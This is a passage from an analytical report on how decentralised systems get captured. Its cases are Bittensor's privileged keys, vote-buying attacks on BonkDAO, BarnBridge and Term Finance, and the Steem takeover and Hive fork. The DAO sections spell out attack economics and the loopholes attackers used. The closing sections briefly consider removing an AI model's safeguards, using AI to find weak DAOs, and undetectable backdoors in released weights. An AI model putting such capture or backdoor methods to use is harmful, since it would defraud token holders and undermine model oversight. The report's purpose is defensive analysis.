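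Sudo also gives its holders power over the blockchain's records. Anyone with suitable computers can compete to add entries to Bitcoin's ledger, but only approved computers can add them to Bittensor's. More than two thirds of these computers, by voting weight, must agree before an entry becomes final. According to Bittensor's documentation in August 2026, privileged administrators can change the list of approved computers. Anyone who captured sudo could therefore replace computers whose operators refused to cooperate.

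If any two of the three keys were enough to act, and each holder independently had a 10% chance of falling to an attacker, the chance of capture would be 2.8%. But the same foundation appointed all three holders. If one person can direct them, the chance rises to 10%, the same as for a single owner.

The foundation has always described this arrangement as temporary, and its roadmap for 2023 and 2024 included "Sudo Decentralization" (Opentensor Foundation, 2023).

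### Covenant AI's departure

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the Triumvirate "decentralization theatre," according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled the three keyholders, resisted giving up authority and changed the network whenever he wanted, without process or consensus.

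Dare also made four specific accusations, which Steeves answered the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported:

- Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments of new TAO to Covenant's subnets. Steeves replied that he had no power to do that. He had sold some of his alpha tokens because the subnets were not running and were set to destroy nearly all of their miners' rewards, and the sales had affected payments in the same way as anyone else's would.
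- Dare accused him of taking away Covenant's power to moderate its own community channels. Steeves said he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism in one channel and had later restored the ability.
- Dare accused him of deprecating Covenant's infrastructure, meaning that he had marked it as obsolete, without consulting anyone. Steeves said he was not sure what this meant, and that Dare had deprecated his own channels.
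- Dare accused him of timing large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant during disputes. Steeves said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and that he had a right to trade.

The accusations about payments and token sales may describe the same events. Steeves could have reduced Covenant's income by selling alpha, which requires no special power, and Covenant could reasonably have seen this as punishment. Even if his denial is true and he could not suspend payments by himself, the keyholders can approve a new payment formula, as they did in July. Steeves did not respond to the claim that he controlled the keyholders.

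Two months later, Steeves, who goes by Const online, conceded in an essay that Bittensor was not yet decentralized in the way Bitcoin is, according to TAO Daily's summary, *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*. He decided its core direction with a small group of trusted engineers. This supports Dare's claim about who ran Bittensor, but it does not show that Steeves used his position to punish Covenant.

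Steeves argued that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions and that decentralizing too early locks in mediocrity. Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, also ran that network for its first two and a half years before giving up control. Steeves pointed out that Bittensor had reserved no tokens for insiders at the start and that anyone could already build a subnet or mine. He expected to hand over the remaining control within about 18 months.

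Bitcoin was worth very little while Nakamoto ran it, which weakens the comparison with Bittensor. TAO's market value was $3.4 billion in March 2026, so capturing Bittensor would be far more profitable than capturing Bitcoin would have been then. Steeves also wrote that he did not listen to "bad actors" who used decentralization as a shield for taking money out of the network. Such people may well exist, but Steeves was deciding which of his own critics were bad actors.

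Covenant's conduct drew harsher criticism than Steeves's did. Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million. Many people called it a rug pull, in which a project's founders sell their holdings and abandon its other investors. The owner of another subnet, known as Fish, said that Steeves had built the first versions of two of Covenant's subnets, given Dare the ownership key to one of them for free and supported him financially. Some of the harshest critics still agreed that the governance concerns had merit.

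TAO fell 15%, from $338 to $285, within two hours of the announcement and later traded at around $262. Subnet tokens lost an estimated $300 million or more. No one can tell how much of this came from Dare's accusations and how much from the sale. The staff could take their research elsewhere, and the model remained available because Covenant had published its weights, but people who had invested in Covenant's subnets had no similar way to avoid their losses.

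### How few wallets hold a majority

Replacing the three keys with a vote weighted by stake might not spread power much. Lui and Sun collected daily snapshots of all 64 subnets active at the time, covering 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 12, 2025. For each subnet, they measured the share of stake held by the richest 1% of wallets and the smallest number of wallets that together held 51% of the stake.

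In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets were enough for a majority of the stake. Token votes in DAOs are often similarly concentrated. Validators' rewards correlated strongly with their stake (0.80 to 0.95), while miners' rewards correlated only weakly with the scores for their work (0.10 to 0.30).

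Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, so they have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor. Their headline number also overstates how concentrated the voting stake was, because it includes miners, who have no vote on scores. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. Wallet counts are also an imperfect measure of control. One person can own several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it appears, while a validator's stake may belong partly to supporters who could move it elsewhere.

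The paper compares a majority of stake with a majority of Bitcoin's computing power, which would let an attacker reverse transactions. On Bittensor, approved computers keep the ledger, so a majority of the stake in a subnet would give control over that subnet's scores and payments but not over the chain. The paper's data end the day before the February 2025 redesign, which Lui and Sun expected to change how power was distributed. They found that stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets, so stake may have become less concentrated since.

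Lui and Sun propose limiting the power of large holders by capping the stake that counts for any wallet at the 88th percentile. The cap would make it harder to form a majority only if large holders could not avoid it by splitting their stake among several wallets.

### Ownership by locked tokens

On the night Covenant left, Steeves proposed letting investors replace a subnet's owner by committing tokens for a long time. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, describes the version that took effect in July. Investors lock up a subnet's alpha tokens on behalf of a key that they would like to see in charge, and the key accumulates a score called conviction. If the lock is permanent, conviction after t days is

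conviction = tokens locked × (1 − e^(−t/43))

Conviction reaches 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. Once a subnet was more than a year old and total conviction exceeded 10% of its tokens, the key with the most conviction took ownership of the subnet, including the owner's share of rewards.

The 10% threshold counted everybody's locks together, so a challenger could win with much less. If many small investors had built up 7% between them, a challenger with a little over 3% might have taken the subnet. The developers changed the test twice in August. After the second change, a single key had to reach 18% alone, which, according to Bittensor's release notes, brought the cost of a takeover back above its level before the first change.

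At these rates, an outsider would have to lock about 28% of the tokens that count toward the test to take over a subnet after 43 days, or 21% to take it over after 86 days. The wait gives other investors time to notice and respond, much as a timelock would. The current owner also has an advantage, because locks in favor of the owner's key count in full immediately. Still, anyone with enough money and patience could take over a subnet, even from a team that had built it well.

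The Triumvirate also controls the terms of the sale. Arbos notes that governance sets how fast conviction grows and fades, and that the keyholders sign upgrades. Turning on takeovers required a sudo transaction, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Although investors can now remove a subnet's owner, they still cannot remove the keyholders.

### A review that passes proposals by default

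Another planned reform would limit the Triumvirate's power. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), one of up to 20 appointed proposers would submit a change, and the three Triumvirate members would have seven days to vote on it. If two of them approved, 16 of the largest validators and the owners of 16 leading subnets would then review the change. One person could qualify in both groups, so there would be at most 32 reviewers.

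The reviewers would have 24 hours, extending to 48 as opposition grew. If at least 75% voted for the change, it would take effect at once. If at least 51% voted against, it would be canceled. Otherwise it would pass when the time ran out.

With 32 reviewers, it would take 17 votes to stop a proposal. An attacker who had won over a proposer and two Triumvirate members would need 16 reviewers to vote yes or not vote, whether because they were asleep, traveling or indifferent. If proposals instead needed 17 approvals to pass, the network might be unable to fix its software when few people voted. But passing proposals by default protects the network best when reviewers pay close attention, and they have only a day or two to understand a complicated change.

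The reviewers also could not propose changes, only block them, and two Triumvirate members could reject anything the reviewers wanted. Replacing a proposer or a Triumvirate member would require a privileged operation, which the Triumvirate would have to approve first. Steeves said in May that he intended to dissolve the foundation. That would remove the keyholders' common employer but would not give anyone else a say in who holds the keys.

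Bittensor's own pages give conflicting accounts of whether this system ever started. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), a preview of the developer documentation edited on June 19, described it as live from June 24. Developers had merged the code on June 9, but only into a development version, according to l0r1s's *Governance* (2025), the public request for the change. The *Governance Plan*, updated on August 3, said the system was not yet running on the main network, and Bittensor's list of upgrades through October includes none that switched it on. The three keys therefore almost certainly still had the final say in late 2026.

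### The emergency stop of July 2024

The foundation's central control has also protected users. In May 2024, according to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), somebody used leaked credentials to publish a fake version of Bittensor's software. When users of the fake version made certain transactions, it stole their private keys. On July 2, the thief began emptying their wallets, taking about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million.

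The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline. The theft began at 7:06 p.m. UTC, and the foundation noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes later. At 7:41 p.m. it put the network's validators behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions, including the thief's. Manifold, a company that builds on Bittensor, and the team behind a bridge to another blockchain worked together to trap some of the stolen money.

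Nobody knows how much more the thief would have taken if the chain had kept running. But the halt was quick, and it would have been much harder to arrange if dozens of strangers had first needed to agree. It also stopped everyone from using their TAO, whether or not they had downloaded the fake program, and the chain was still halted about 35 hours later.

The victims had separate wallets and keys, so in that sense control of their money was widely distributed. The fake program was a common-cause failure because it reached them through an official channel they all trusted. The danger remains. In March 2026, a compromised version of Bittensor's official wallet software was available for about 48 hours, according to StepSecurity.

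According to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*, in April 2026 the foundation planned to spread the job of running the chain among several organizations, partly to make it harder to shut down. That would protect users if the foundation abused its power to halt the chain, but it could also slow the response to the next theft. The two-stage review would not make up for that delay, because immediate approval of an emergency measure would require votes from two Triumvirate members and 24 of 32 reviewers. In 2024, the foundation stopped the chain 35 minutes after the theft began.

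## BonkDAO: buying a majority of the votes

Unlike Bittensor's three keys, the deciding votes in many DAOs are for sale. On July 6, 2026, an anonymous attacker used about 1% of the supply of a token called BONK to empty BonkDAO's treasury of about $20 million, without stealing a key or breaking any software.

BONK is a dog-themed memecoin, a digital currency built around a joke. It has traded on the Solana blockchain since December 2022. BonkDAO's members voted on how to spend a community treasury, and each token carried one vote.

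### How the vote went

On June 30, someone submitted a proposal to BonkDAO. According to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026), the submitter presented it as an effort to rebuild the organization. Halborn, another security company, describes it as a promise to reward people who voted yes. The proposal also contained an instruction to send 4.43 trillion BONK, nearly the whole treasury, to a wallet that the submitter controlled. Anyone could read the instruction from the first day, but they had to look beyond the proposal's description to find it.

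BonkDAO's rules made the attack easy. Anyone with 100 million BONK, worth about $500, could submit a binding proposal. To pass, it needed yes votes equal to 1% of the token supply. If it passed, it took effect immediately, and nobody had to give a second approval before money left the treasury.

On July 4 and 5, a different wallet acquired about 882 billion BONK, just over the 880 billion it needed. QuillAudits and Halborn both put the cost at about $4.4 million. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $8 million of purchases plus some borrowed tokens. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the market price, at which 1% of the supply was worth between $4 million and $4.5 million.

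The attacker voted shortly before the deadline. Six other wallets took part, and the votes against came to less than a thousandth of the votes in favor. The transaction that closed the vote, at 9:42 a.m. UTC on July 6, also moved the treasury's tokens out.

The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026) reported that BonkDAO had announced it was "the target of a malicious governance proposal" and had notified law enforcement. According to The Defiant, BonkDAO had also identified the exchange wallets the attacker used to buy the votes. The South Korean exchange Upbit suspended deposits and withdrawals of BONK. By then the attacker had started selling the voting tokens. Chainalysis traced $188,000 of the stolen money to an exchange and the remaining $19 million to a multisig with three keyholders, all linked to the attacker.

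### When buying votes pays

Suppose an attacker can buy enough votes for C and sell them afterwards for R, and that a winning vote unlocks assets worth V. If the attempt has a probability p of succeeding, it pays on average when

p × V > C − R

leaving aside fees and interest. QuillAudits concludes that a voting threshold protects a treasury only if reaching it costs more than the treasury is worth. This advice is too optimistic, because it leaves out R. Voting does not use up a token, so the attacker can sell it again.

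BONK's price fell by a little over 9% on the day of the attack. An attacker who paid $4.4 million for votes and sold them 9% lower would lose about $400,000 to gain $20 million. At those prices, the attempt was worth making even with a 2% chance of success. If BonkDAO had required 5% of the supply, the votes would have cost about $22 million, more than the treasury held, but a 9% loss would still have been only $2 million. The true loss would be larger, because buying and selling that many tokens would move the price much further, but nobody can know in advance by how much.

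BonkDAO also held its treasury in its own token, BONK. The treasury contained about 5% of all BONK and 1% was enough to control it, so the attacker gained about five tokens for each one used to vote, whatever the token's price.

BarnBridge's votes, by contrast, had become almost worthless, but the assets they controlled had not. BarnBridge was an investment service on the Ethereum blockchain that wound down in 2023, the year it settled charges with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Revoke.cash's *BarnBridge Governance Attack*. Its developers left the voting system running. Users had given BarnBridge's software permission to move USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, out of their wallets, and about 50 had never withdrawn that permission.

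In July 2026, an attacker spent about $600 on BarnBridge's tokens and locked them up to vote. This gave the attacker 43% of the total voting power, according to BlockSec's *~$1.35M Lost* (2026). BarnBridge's rules were much stricter than BonkDAO's. To pass, a proposal needed 40% of the voting power to be cast and 60% of those votes to be in favor. It also had to wait two days before the vote and two more after passing. The attacker met both thresholds alone, with a proposal disguised as a routine upgrade. Holders of just over half the remaining votes could have defeated it, but none voted. The attacker took about $777,000, some 1,300 times the cost of the votes, and would have profited even if the tokens had become worthless.

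V includes everything a winning vote can reach. For BarnBridge, that included the wallets of people who may have forgotten it existed, and the treasury was irrelevant to the calculation.

### Other takeovers

Attackers had captured DAOs with borrowed votes before. In April 2022, someone used a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction, to briefly hold a majority of the votes in a project called Beanstalk. The borrower passed a proposal, took about $182 million and repaid the loan. In such a case, C − R is only the cost of borrowing.

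Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven takeovers between June 9 and August 6, 2026, with losses of about $22 million, most of it BonkDAO's. The first target was Token of Power, which had only 16,384 tokens. An attacker acquired just over half of them, voted to create 10 billion more, and sold them for $1.59 million. Attackers used borrowed votes again to take over the project Unicly. Like several of the companies that analyze these attacks, Blockaid sells protection against them, so it has a reason to make the threat look large. However, anyone can check the votes and transfers on public blockchains.

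Term Finance lost about $8.5 million on August 23. It ran vaults, pools of depositors' money that professional managers lent out. Managers could change how a vault worked, but each change was delayed seven days so that depositors could veto it. To vote, depositors first had to convert their shares into voting tokens, and almost none did. Nobody voted in any of the five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026, according to Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*.

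In the largest vault, only one account had registered to vote, with 0.05 of a share. The attacker deposited half an ether, about $1,000, and converted it into voting tokens. This was 0.017% of the vault's deposits but gave the attacker almost 91% of its votes. In each of five smaller vaults, where nobody had registered, $5 bought every vote. Nexus Mutual's account shows that the attacker held a majority of the registered votes, although very few had been registered. An earlier analysis, Sawinyh (2026) in *Term Finance*, published on the day of the attack, had concluded from the 0.017% that the attacker had not needed a majority.

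| System | Spent on votes | Taken | Taken per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO | $4.4 million | $20 million | $4.50 |
| Neutron | $20,200 | $1.8 million | $90 |
| BarnBridge | $600 | $777,000 | $1,300 |
| Term Finance | about $1,000 | $8.5 million | $8,500 |

The Neutron blockchain went into maintenance mode in June. In September, someone bought enough of its votes to take over two applications holding $9.5 million, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. In late October, an attacker won control of the DAO Hifi Finance in a last-minute vote, and about $1 million in collateral moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*.

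### The attack that Reserve's holders stopped

Earlier in 2026, an attacker tried something similar against hyUSD, a token made with software from a project called Reserve. The token had been dormant for over a year. The attacker's proposal would have replaced two of the token's main programs with unverified ones, exposing about $80,000 in deposits and the governance tokens that holders had staked on hyUSD.

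ABC Labs, which develops Reserve, received an automatic alert as soon as the proposal appeared. It investigated the proposer's wallet and warned the community on Telegram. Holders then staked enough tokens against the proposal to outweigh the attacker, who withdrew within 24 hours. This account comes from *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) by Hypernative, which sold ABC Labs the alert system and so emphasizes the value of alerts.

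BonkDAO's members had six days to find a publicly visible instruction, and BONK was far more widely held than a dormant token. Reserve's holders had an advantage over BonkDAO's members because one company was paid to watch and knew how to reach the holders. The holders made the decision together, but they depended on a central party to tell them a decision was needed.

Some other DAOs have relied on outsiders to stop suspicious proposals. In August 2026, the exchange Binance said it had helped stop one aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours left (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

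### Why so few tokens vote

Apathy explains some of the low turnout, but the rules of DAOs also contribute. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 active DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum. The researchers read the software that governs each DAO and measured who could vote as of September 1, 2025. They found that rules on registration, staking and delegation concentrate power, even though these rules have sensible purposes.

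When a DAO requires registration, a token carries no vote until its owner signs up. DAOs need some such rule because they hold many of their own tokens and employees hold others they have not yet earned, and neither kind should vote. A DAO can exclude these tokens by keeping them in wallets that cannot register. But many legitimate owners don't register either. In 32 of the 36 DAOs that require registration, fewer than half of the eligible tokens were registered. At Uniswap, a large service for trading tokens, the share was about 31%. Anyone who controls just over half of Uniswap's registered tokens, less than 10% of the supply, can outvote all the other registered holders.

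Registration does not always keep out the tokens it is meant to exclude, which gives insiders votes they should not have. Pahari and colleagues found that treasury tokens were registered to vote in one DAO, and that tokens their holders had not yet earned were registered in five.

In 15 of the DAOs, registering also requires staking the tokens for a set time. People who cannot sell their tokens have a stronger interest in the organization's future. The rule also makes an attack riskier, because an attacker who must hold the tokens for months may have to sell them after the price has collapsed. But it also gives owners who may need their money a good reason not to vote. At Yearn, an investment service, less than 5% of eligible tokens were staked. BarnBridge also required staking, but this gave little protection once an attacker could buy the tokens for a total of $600.

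Delegation lets token owners who don't follow every proposal assign their votes to somebody who does. This can protect against a buyer, because active delegates cast large numbers of votes, but it also leaves fewer people for an attacker to persuade, threaten or bribe. Pahari and colleagues cite earlier research on Compound, a lending service, where three voters, on average, held most of the votes cast. Another study they cite found that in most DAOs three wallets held more than half of the votes cast, so an attacker who won over the people controlling those wallets would not need to buy tokens.

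Exchanges can also vote with their customers' tokens, as they did in the capture of the Steem blockchain, so a token with many owners may still have few voters.

### What the defenses cost

Most remedies that security companies recommend would have stopped at least one of these attacks, but nearly all of those remedies also give a small group more power over everyone else's decisions.

Raising the quorum, the minimum number of votes for a valid decision, makes control more expensive if the quorum is a share of all tokens. At BarnBridge and Term it was a share of registered tokens, so it shrank as people left. But a quorum of 40% of all tokens would prevent most of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied from making any decision, because fewer than 40% of their tokens are registered. Even a lower quorum would let a few large holders block any proposal by not voting.

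DAOs can also count votes as of an earlier date. This defeats flash loans, because tokens borrowed today would not count. It would also have made the BonkDAO attack harder. The attacker bought most of the votes four or five days after submitting the proposal. If only tokens held on June 30 had counted, the attacker would have had to buy them earlier and bear the risk of a price fall for longer. But the same rule excludes defenders who arrive late. Reserve's holders won by staking tokens after they learned of the attack. At Term, the largest depositor owned nearly all of the main vault but registered more than an hour after the money was gone. Late registrations did save two of Term's other vaults. Counting from an earlier date favors people who are always registered, who are often founders, funds and professional delegates.

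A timelock would have given BonkDAO's members a chance to react after the vote. BarnBridge's proposal waited two days after passing, although Blockaid lists the lack of any delay among the failures "in every incident." Sandmark's *BarnBridge Becomes Second Dormant-DAO Takeover in a Month, BlockSec Warns* (2026) reported that Blockaid had warned the day before the theft that old BarnBridge proposals could put users' money at risk. The users could have withdrawn their old permissions in that time, but most were no longer paying attention, and nobody still running the project cancelled the proposal.

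Term's seven-day delay failed because the attacker's proposal switched it off and then moved the money in the same transaction. A delay is useless if an ordinary vote can remove it immediately. It also has to be long enough for depositors to withdraw. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* points out that a seven-day delay doesn't protect depositors who need ten days to withdraw.

Somebody must have the power to cancel a bad decision during the delay. Term gave that power to all depositors, and a change went ahead unless they objected. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) noted that a successful veto would have invalidated the transaction, but depositors were not using their veto power. The review that Bittensor plans would also pass proposals by default.

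The alternative is to require a small council or multisig to approve large transfers, so that an attacker has to capture the council as well as win the vote. This is probably the best protection for a treasury that few members watch, but it also lets the council veto legitimate spending. If the council can act alone, it becomes a target itself. In April 2026, thieves took over the powers of the security council at Drift, a trading service, and stole about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Blockaid sells an automated signer that withholds approval from transactions it classifies as malicious, and a DAO that installed it would give a security company a veto.

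Emergency stops concentrate power even more. After the Neutron attack, the operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, halted the network for about 24 hours. While it was down, they moved about 1.73 million of its tokens from the attacker's wallet to a multisig controlled by a group of companies. The halts prevented the attacker from cashing out the full $9.5 million. The transfer also showed that these companies, acting together, could take anyone's tokens.

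A DAO can also reduce V instead of raising the price of votes. If BonkDAO had let each vote spend at most 1% of its treasury, the attacker would have risked losing about $400,000 on the tokens to gain $200,000. Large projects would have needed several votes, but no council would have gained a veto. The limit would have to cover rule changes as well as payments, or an attacker could vote to remove it. For the same reason, it would help to prevent ordinary votes from creating new tokens, which can carry new votes. Of the 48 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study, 19 put no limit on how many new tokens they could create.

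### Takeover or theft?

Some people thought BonkDAO's attacker had done nothing wrong. The vote followed the rules, and anyone could have bought the same tokens. *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?* (Castro, 2026) quotes Phil Fogel, co-founder of a financial risk company, who called the attack "a hostile takeover of an entity trading below its liquidation value." In ordinary finance, a company worth less than its assets attracts buyers who want to break it up, and the threat of a takeover gives managers a reason to do better. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro argued that votes bought on the open market for $4 million are easier to defend than much of the power in other DAOs, where insiders were given their tokens.

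Shapiro is right that the way insiders get their votes deserves as much scrutiny. But the comparison with a takeover fails because of who gets the money. Someone who buys 1% of a company and persuades the other shareholders to liquidate it receives 1% of the proceeds, which for BonkDAO would have been about $200,000. The attacker took everything, including the share that belonged to the owners of the other 99% of the tokens. The misleading description also makes it hard to argue that the attacker acted openly.

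Patrick Quinn, a lawyer who specializes in blockchains, told Castro that corporate law would "almost certainly invalidate" a vote by shareholders to pay themselves a company's funds. A DAO's members might have a harder case, because they would probably have to show that the attacker owed them a duty of loyalty, which is less clear if the DAO never adopted a corporate structure. Quinn thought they could also sue for fraud, theft or unjust enrichment. Whatever a court decides, the attack was a capture in the sense used here. BonkDAO's software permitted the transfer, but its members had set up the treasury for the community, not for anyone who could briefly collect 1% of the votes.

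### Votes over an AI model

The same condition would apply to a DAO that controlled an AI model, but V would be much harder to estimate. A treasury has a market price, whereas control of a model may be worth very different amounts to a competitor who wants to delay its release, a criminal who wants its safeguards removed and a government that wants to use it in a war. All of them could benefit without selling anything. The price of the governance token mainly reflects what investors expect to earn from it, so it could be far below what control is worth to the most dangerous buyer.

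Bittensor's conviction rule avoids some of BonkDAO's weaknesses, because challengers for a subnet cannot win with a flash loan or sell immediately afterwards. But having to wait would not deter a buyer who wanted control of the subnet rather than a quick profit.

AI may also make weak DAOs easier to find. Sentora expects attackers to use general-purpose models to search public software and voting records for valuable treasuries that few people defend. This search once required a specialist.

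The operators of a blockchain can sometimes take back stolen tokens, as they did on Cosmos Hub, but nobody can take back published weights. It would therefore be safer to let token holders vote on a model's budget or terms of use, which a later vote can change, than on whether to publish its weights.

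## Steem and open-weight models: leaving a captured system

People who lose a vote, as BonkDAO's members did, may still be able to leave and take a copy of the system with them. In 2020, much of the community around a blockchain called Steem did this after an entrepreneur took control of it. Users of open-weight AI models can leave in a similar way, but they can take less with them.

### How Steem chose its producers

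Steem launched in March 2016 as a blockchain for social applications. The best known is Steemit, a discussion site similar to Reddit that pays people who write popular posts in a currency called STEEM. Twenty-one block producers took turns adding entries to the blockchain's ledger. STEEM holders elected 20 of them, and the last seat rotated among the runners-up. If 17 producers agreed, they could change the software, freeze an account or reverse a transaction.

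Holders had to stake their coins to vote, and could withdraw them only in portions over thirteen weeks. A holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carried the full weight of the holder's stake. Holders could also hand their voting power to a proxy.

Steemit Inc., the company that launched the chain, held about 20% of all STEEM. It had issued these coins to itself at the start and promised not to vote with them. On February 14, 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the TRON blockchain, announced that he had bought the company. Sun had not made that promise. Nine days later, the producers changed the software so that five accounts, including the company's main one, could not transfer coins or vote. Sun blamed the freeze on "malicious hackers." The producers were enforcing an old commitment, but they also froze property that Sun had just paid for, and he had nobody to appeal to.

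### The takeover

Chao Li, a computer scientist in Beijing, led three studies of Steem's voting records. One of them, *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy et al., 2023), found that the takeover on March 2 lasted 44 minutes. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked STEEM worth $7.47 million. They and six other accounts gave their voting power to a single proxy. Over the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates with almost no previous support. All 20 won seats, and the former producers each fell 20 places in the ranking. In the last nine minutes, the new producers lifted the freeze, and votes backed by Steemit Inc.'s coins also went to the same 20 candidates.

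Some of the decisive votes came from exchanges, which hold coins for customers who want to trade them. In *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched for accounts that started voting after at least a year of inactivity and chose a combination of candidates that nobody had chosen before. They found nine on the day of the takeover, and eight of these had changed their votes together. Three belonged to the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which had never voted in a Steem election. Another three were accounts the producers had frozen.

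Sun defended the takeover the next day. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes and denied that anyone had bribed them, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Steemit's lead blockchain developer and its head of communications resigned. But the exchanges had already helped to unlock Steemit Inc.'s coins, and withdrawing their votes did not lock the coins again. Poloniex kept voting for about two and a half months.

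The exchanges' customers had deposited coins to trade them, not to choose who governed Steem. The exchanges could still vote with those coins because Steem's software recorded only which account held a coin, not who owned it. An attacker therefore needed to persuade only a few companies instead of a great many owners. Vitalik Buterin compared the arrangement to a bribe in which exchanges offered convenience and received votes in return.

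Exchanges usually promise not to vote with customers' tokens, but nothing guarantees they will keep the promise, as *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) points out. Anyone can monitor the exchanges' public wallets for signs of voting. On Steem, monitoring would have given the community about half an hour's warning.

### Why 17 seats cost no more than one

On Steem, anyone with enough votes to win one producer seat against united opponents could win all 20, because each coin could support 30 candidates at full weight. The rule that 17 producers had to agree was therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears.

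Suppose an attacker controls voting power A and the defenders control D. Each of the attacker's candidates receives A and each of the defenders' receives D, so the attacker wins every elected seat if A is greater than D. Now suppose that holders had to divide their voting power among the candidates they supported. The attacker would need to spread A over 17 candidates. Leaving aside the rotating seat, the defenders would need to save only four seats, so they could spread D over four candidates. The attacker would then win only if

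A / 17 > D / 4, or A > 4.25 × D

The attacker would need more than four times the defenders' voting power, instead of slightly more than theirs. TRON's own elections require voters to divide their power this way.

This change would also make it easier to block decisions. Anyone with more than 4/21 of the votes, or about 19%, could hold four seats and block any change to the software. If Sun had voted before the producers acted, Steemit Inc.'s coins would have been enough to prevent the freeze. The calculation assumes that the defenders agree on four candidates, but at Steem they had scattered many of their votes among candidates with little chance of winning.

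Many coins did not count in the vote because they were not staked. Li, Xu and Duan (2023), in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, found that only about half of all STEEM was staked before the takeover, rising to about 65% that month. They suggest that the attackers used the additional 15%, although defenders may have staked some of it. They also found that if the most influential voter had not voted, at most a fifth of the seats would have changed hands before February 2020, but nearly all of them would have in March.

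A freeze did hold on EOSIO, a blockchain with a similar voting system. In December 2021, the company that had launched EOSIO planned to transfer about 6% of the coin supply to another company, and the producers blocked it from controlling those coins. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. But the stake was also less than a third as large as Steemit Inc.'s, so the voting system may not be the only reason the freeze held.

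### Hive

Steem's users fought back at first. A respected member published a list of producers to support, and within a day users had voted or delegated their votes nearly 40,000 times, a hundred times the usual daily number. Ten days later, all the producers on the list ranked in the top 25. But Steemit Inc. could still vote with its coins, and the original producers decided to leave rather than continue a losing fight.

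On March 20, they launched a fork called Hive. It copied Steem's ledger, including users' accounts, but left out Steemit Inc.'s stake. Of the 27 leading producers whom Li and colleagues followed on Hive, only two stopped producing blocks after the takeover. On Steem, all the old leaders lost their positions within two months, and only one of the 20 producers who replaced them had produced a block there before.

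Li and colleagues also counted the smallest number of voters who together accounted for more than half of the blocks. The number fell from 49 to 2 around the day of the takeover and recovered to 14 before the fork. After the fork it was 29 on Hive and 5 on Steem. Hive was much less concentrated than the chain its members had left, but more concentrated than Steem had been before Sun arrived.

Steem's users escaped Sun's control by moving to Hive after they had lost the vote, when no threshold could have protected them. The software and the ledger were public, so they needed neither Sun's permission nor a majority to leave. In Hive's first two weeks, its token was worth at least as much as Steem's, so people who had held STEEM before the fork kept something of value even if they stopped using the old chain. They lost the Steem name, the Steemit website and the benefits of a single community.

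People also left coins behind. In May 2020, the new Steem producers announced they would seize 23.6 million STEEM, worth about $6.3 million, from 64 accounts they accused of threatening the chain, according to CoinDesk (2020). One owner expected to lose about $1 million. Somebody diverted the confiscated coins to Bittrex, so their fate again depended on an exchange. Bittrex reluctantly said it would return them to a Steem wallet, as *Caught Up in Steem Squabble, Bittrex to Return Tokens* (2020) reported.

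People's ties to one another can make leaving hard even when the software makes it easy. Ba, Dileo and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks* that groups on the margins of Steem's community were more likely to move to Hive than groups near its center. Members of close-knit groups that exchanged money were more likely to stay.

### What a downloaded model preserves

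Publishing an AI model's weights gives users a similar chance to leave. Users can run their own copies and fine-tune them, which means training them further for a particular purpose. If somebody captures the developer, they cannot force a harmful update on existing copies or switch them off the way Anthropic had to switch off Fable in June 2026. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, its published model stayed available for the same reason.

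The user keeps the model as it stands, including any flaws. Hive's founders could find the disputed stake in a public ledger and leave it out, but nobody can reliably find a backdoor by reading billions of weights. If an attacker captures the developer before a model's release, every copy may carry the damage.

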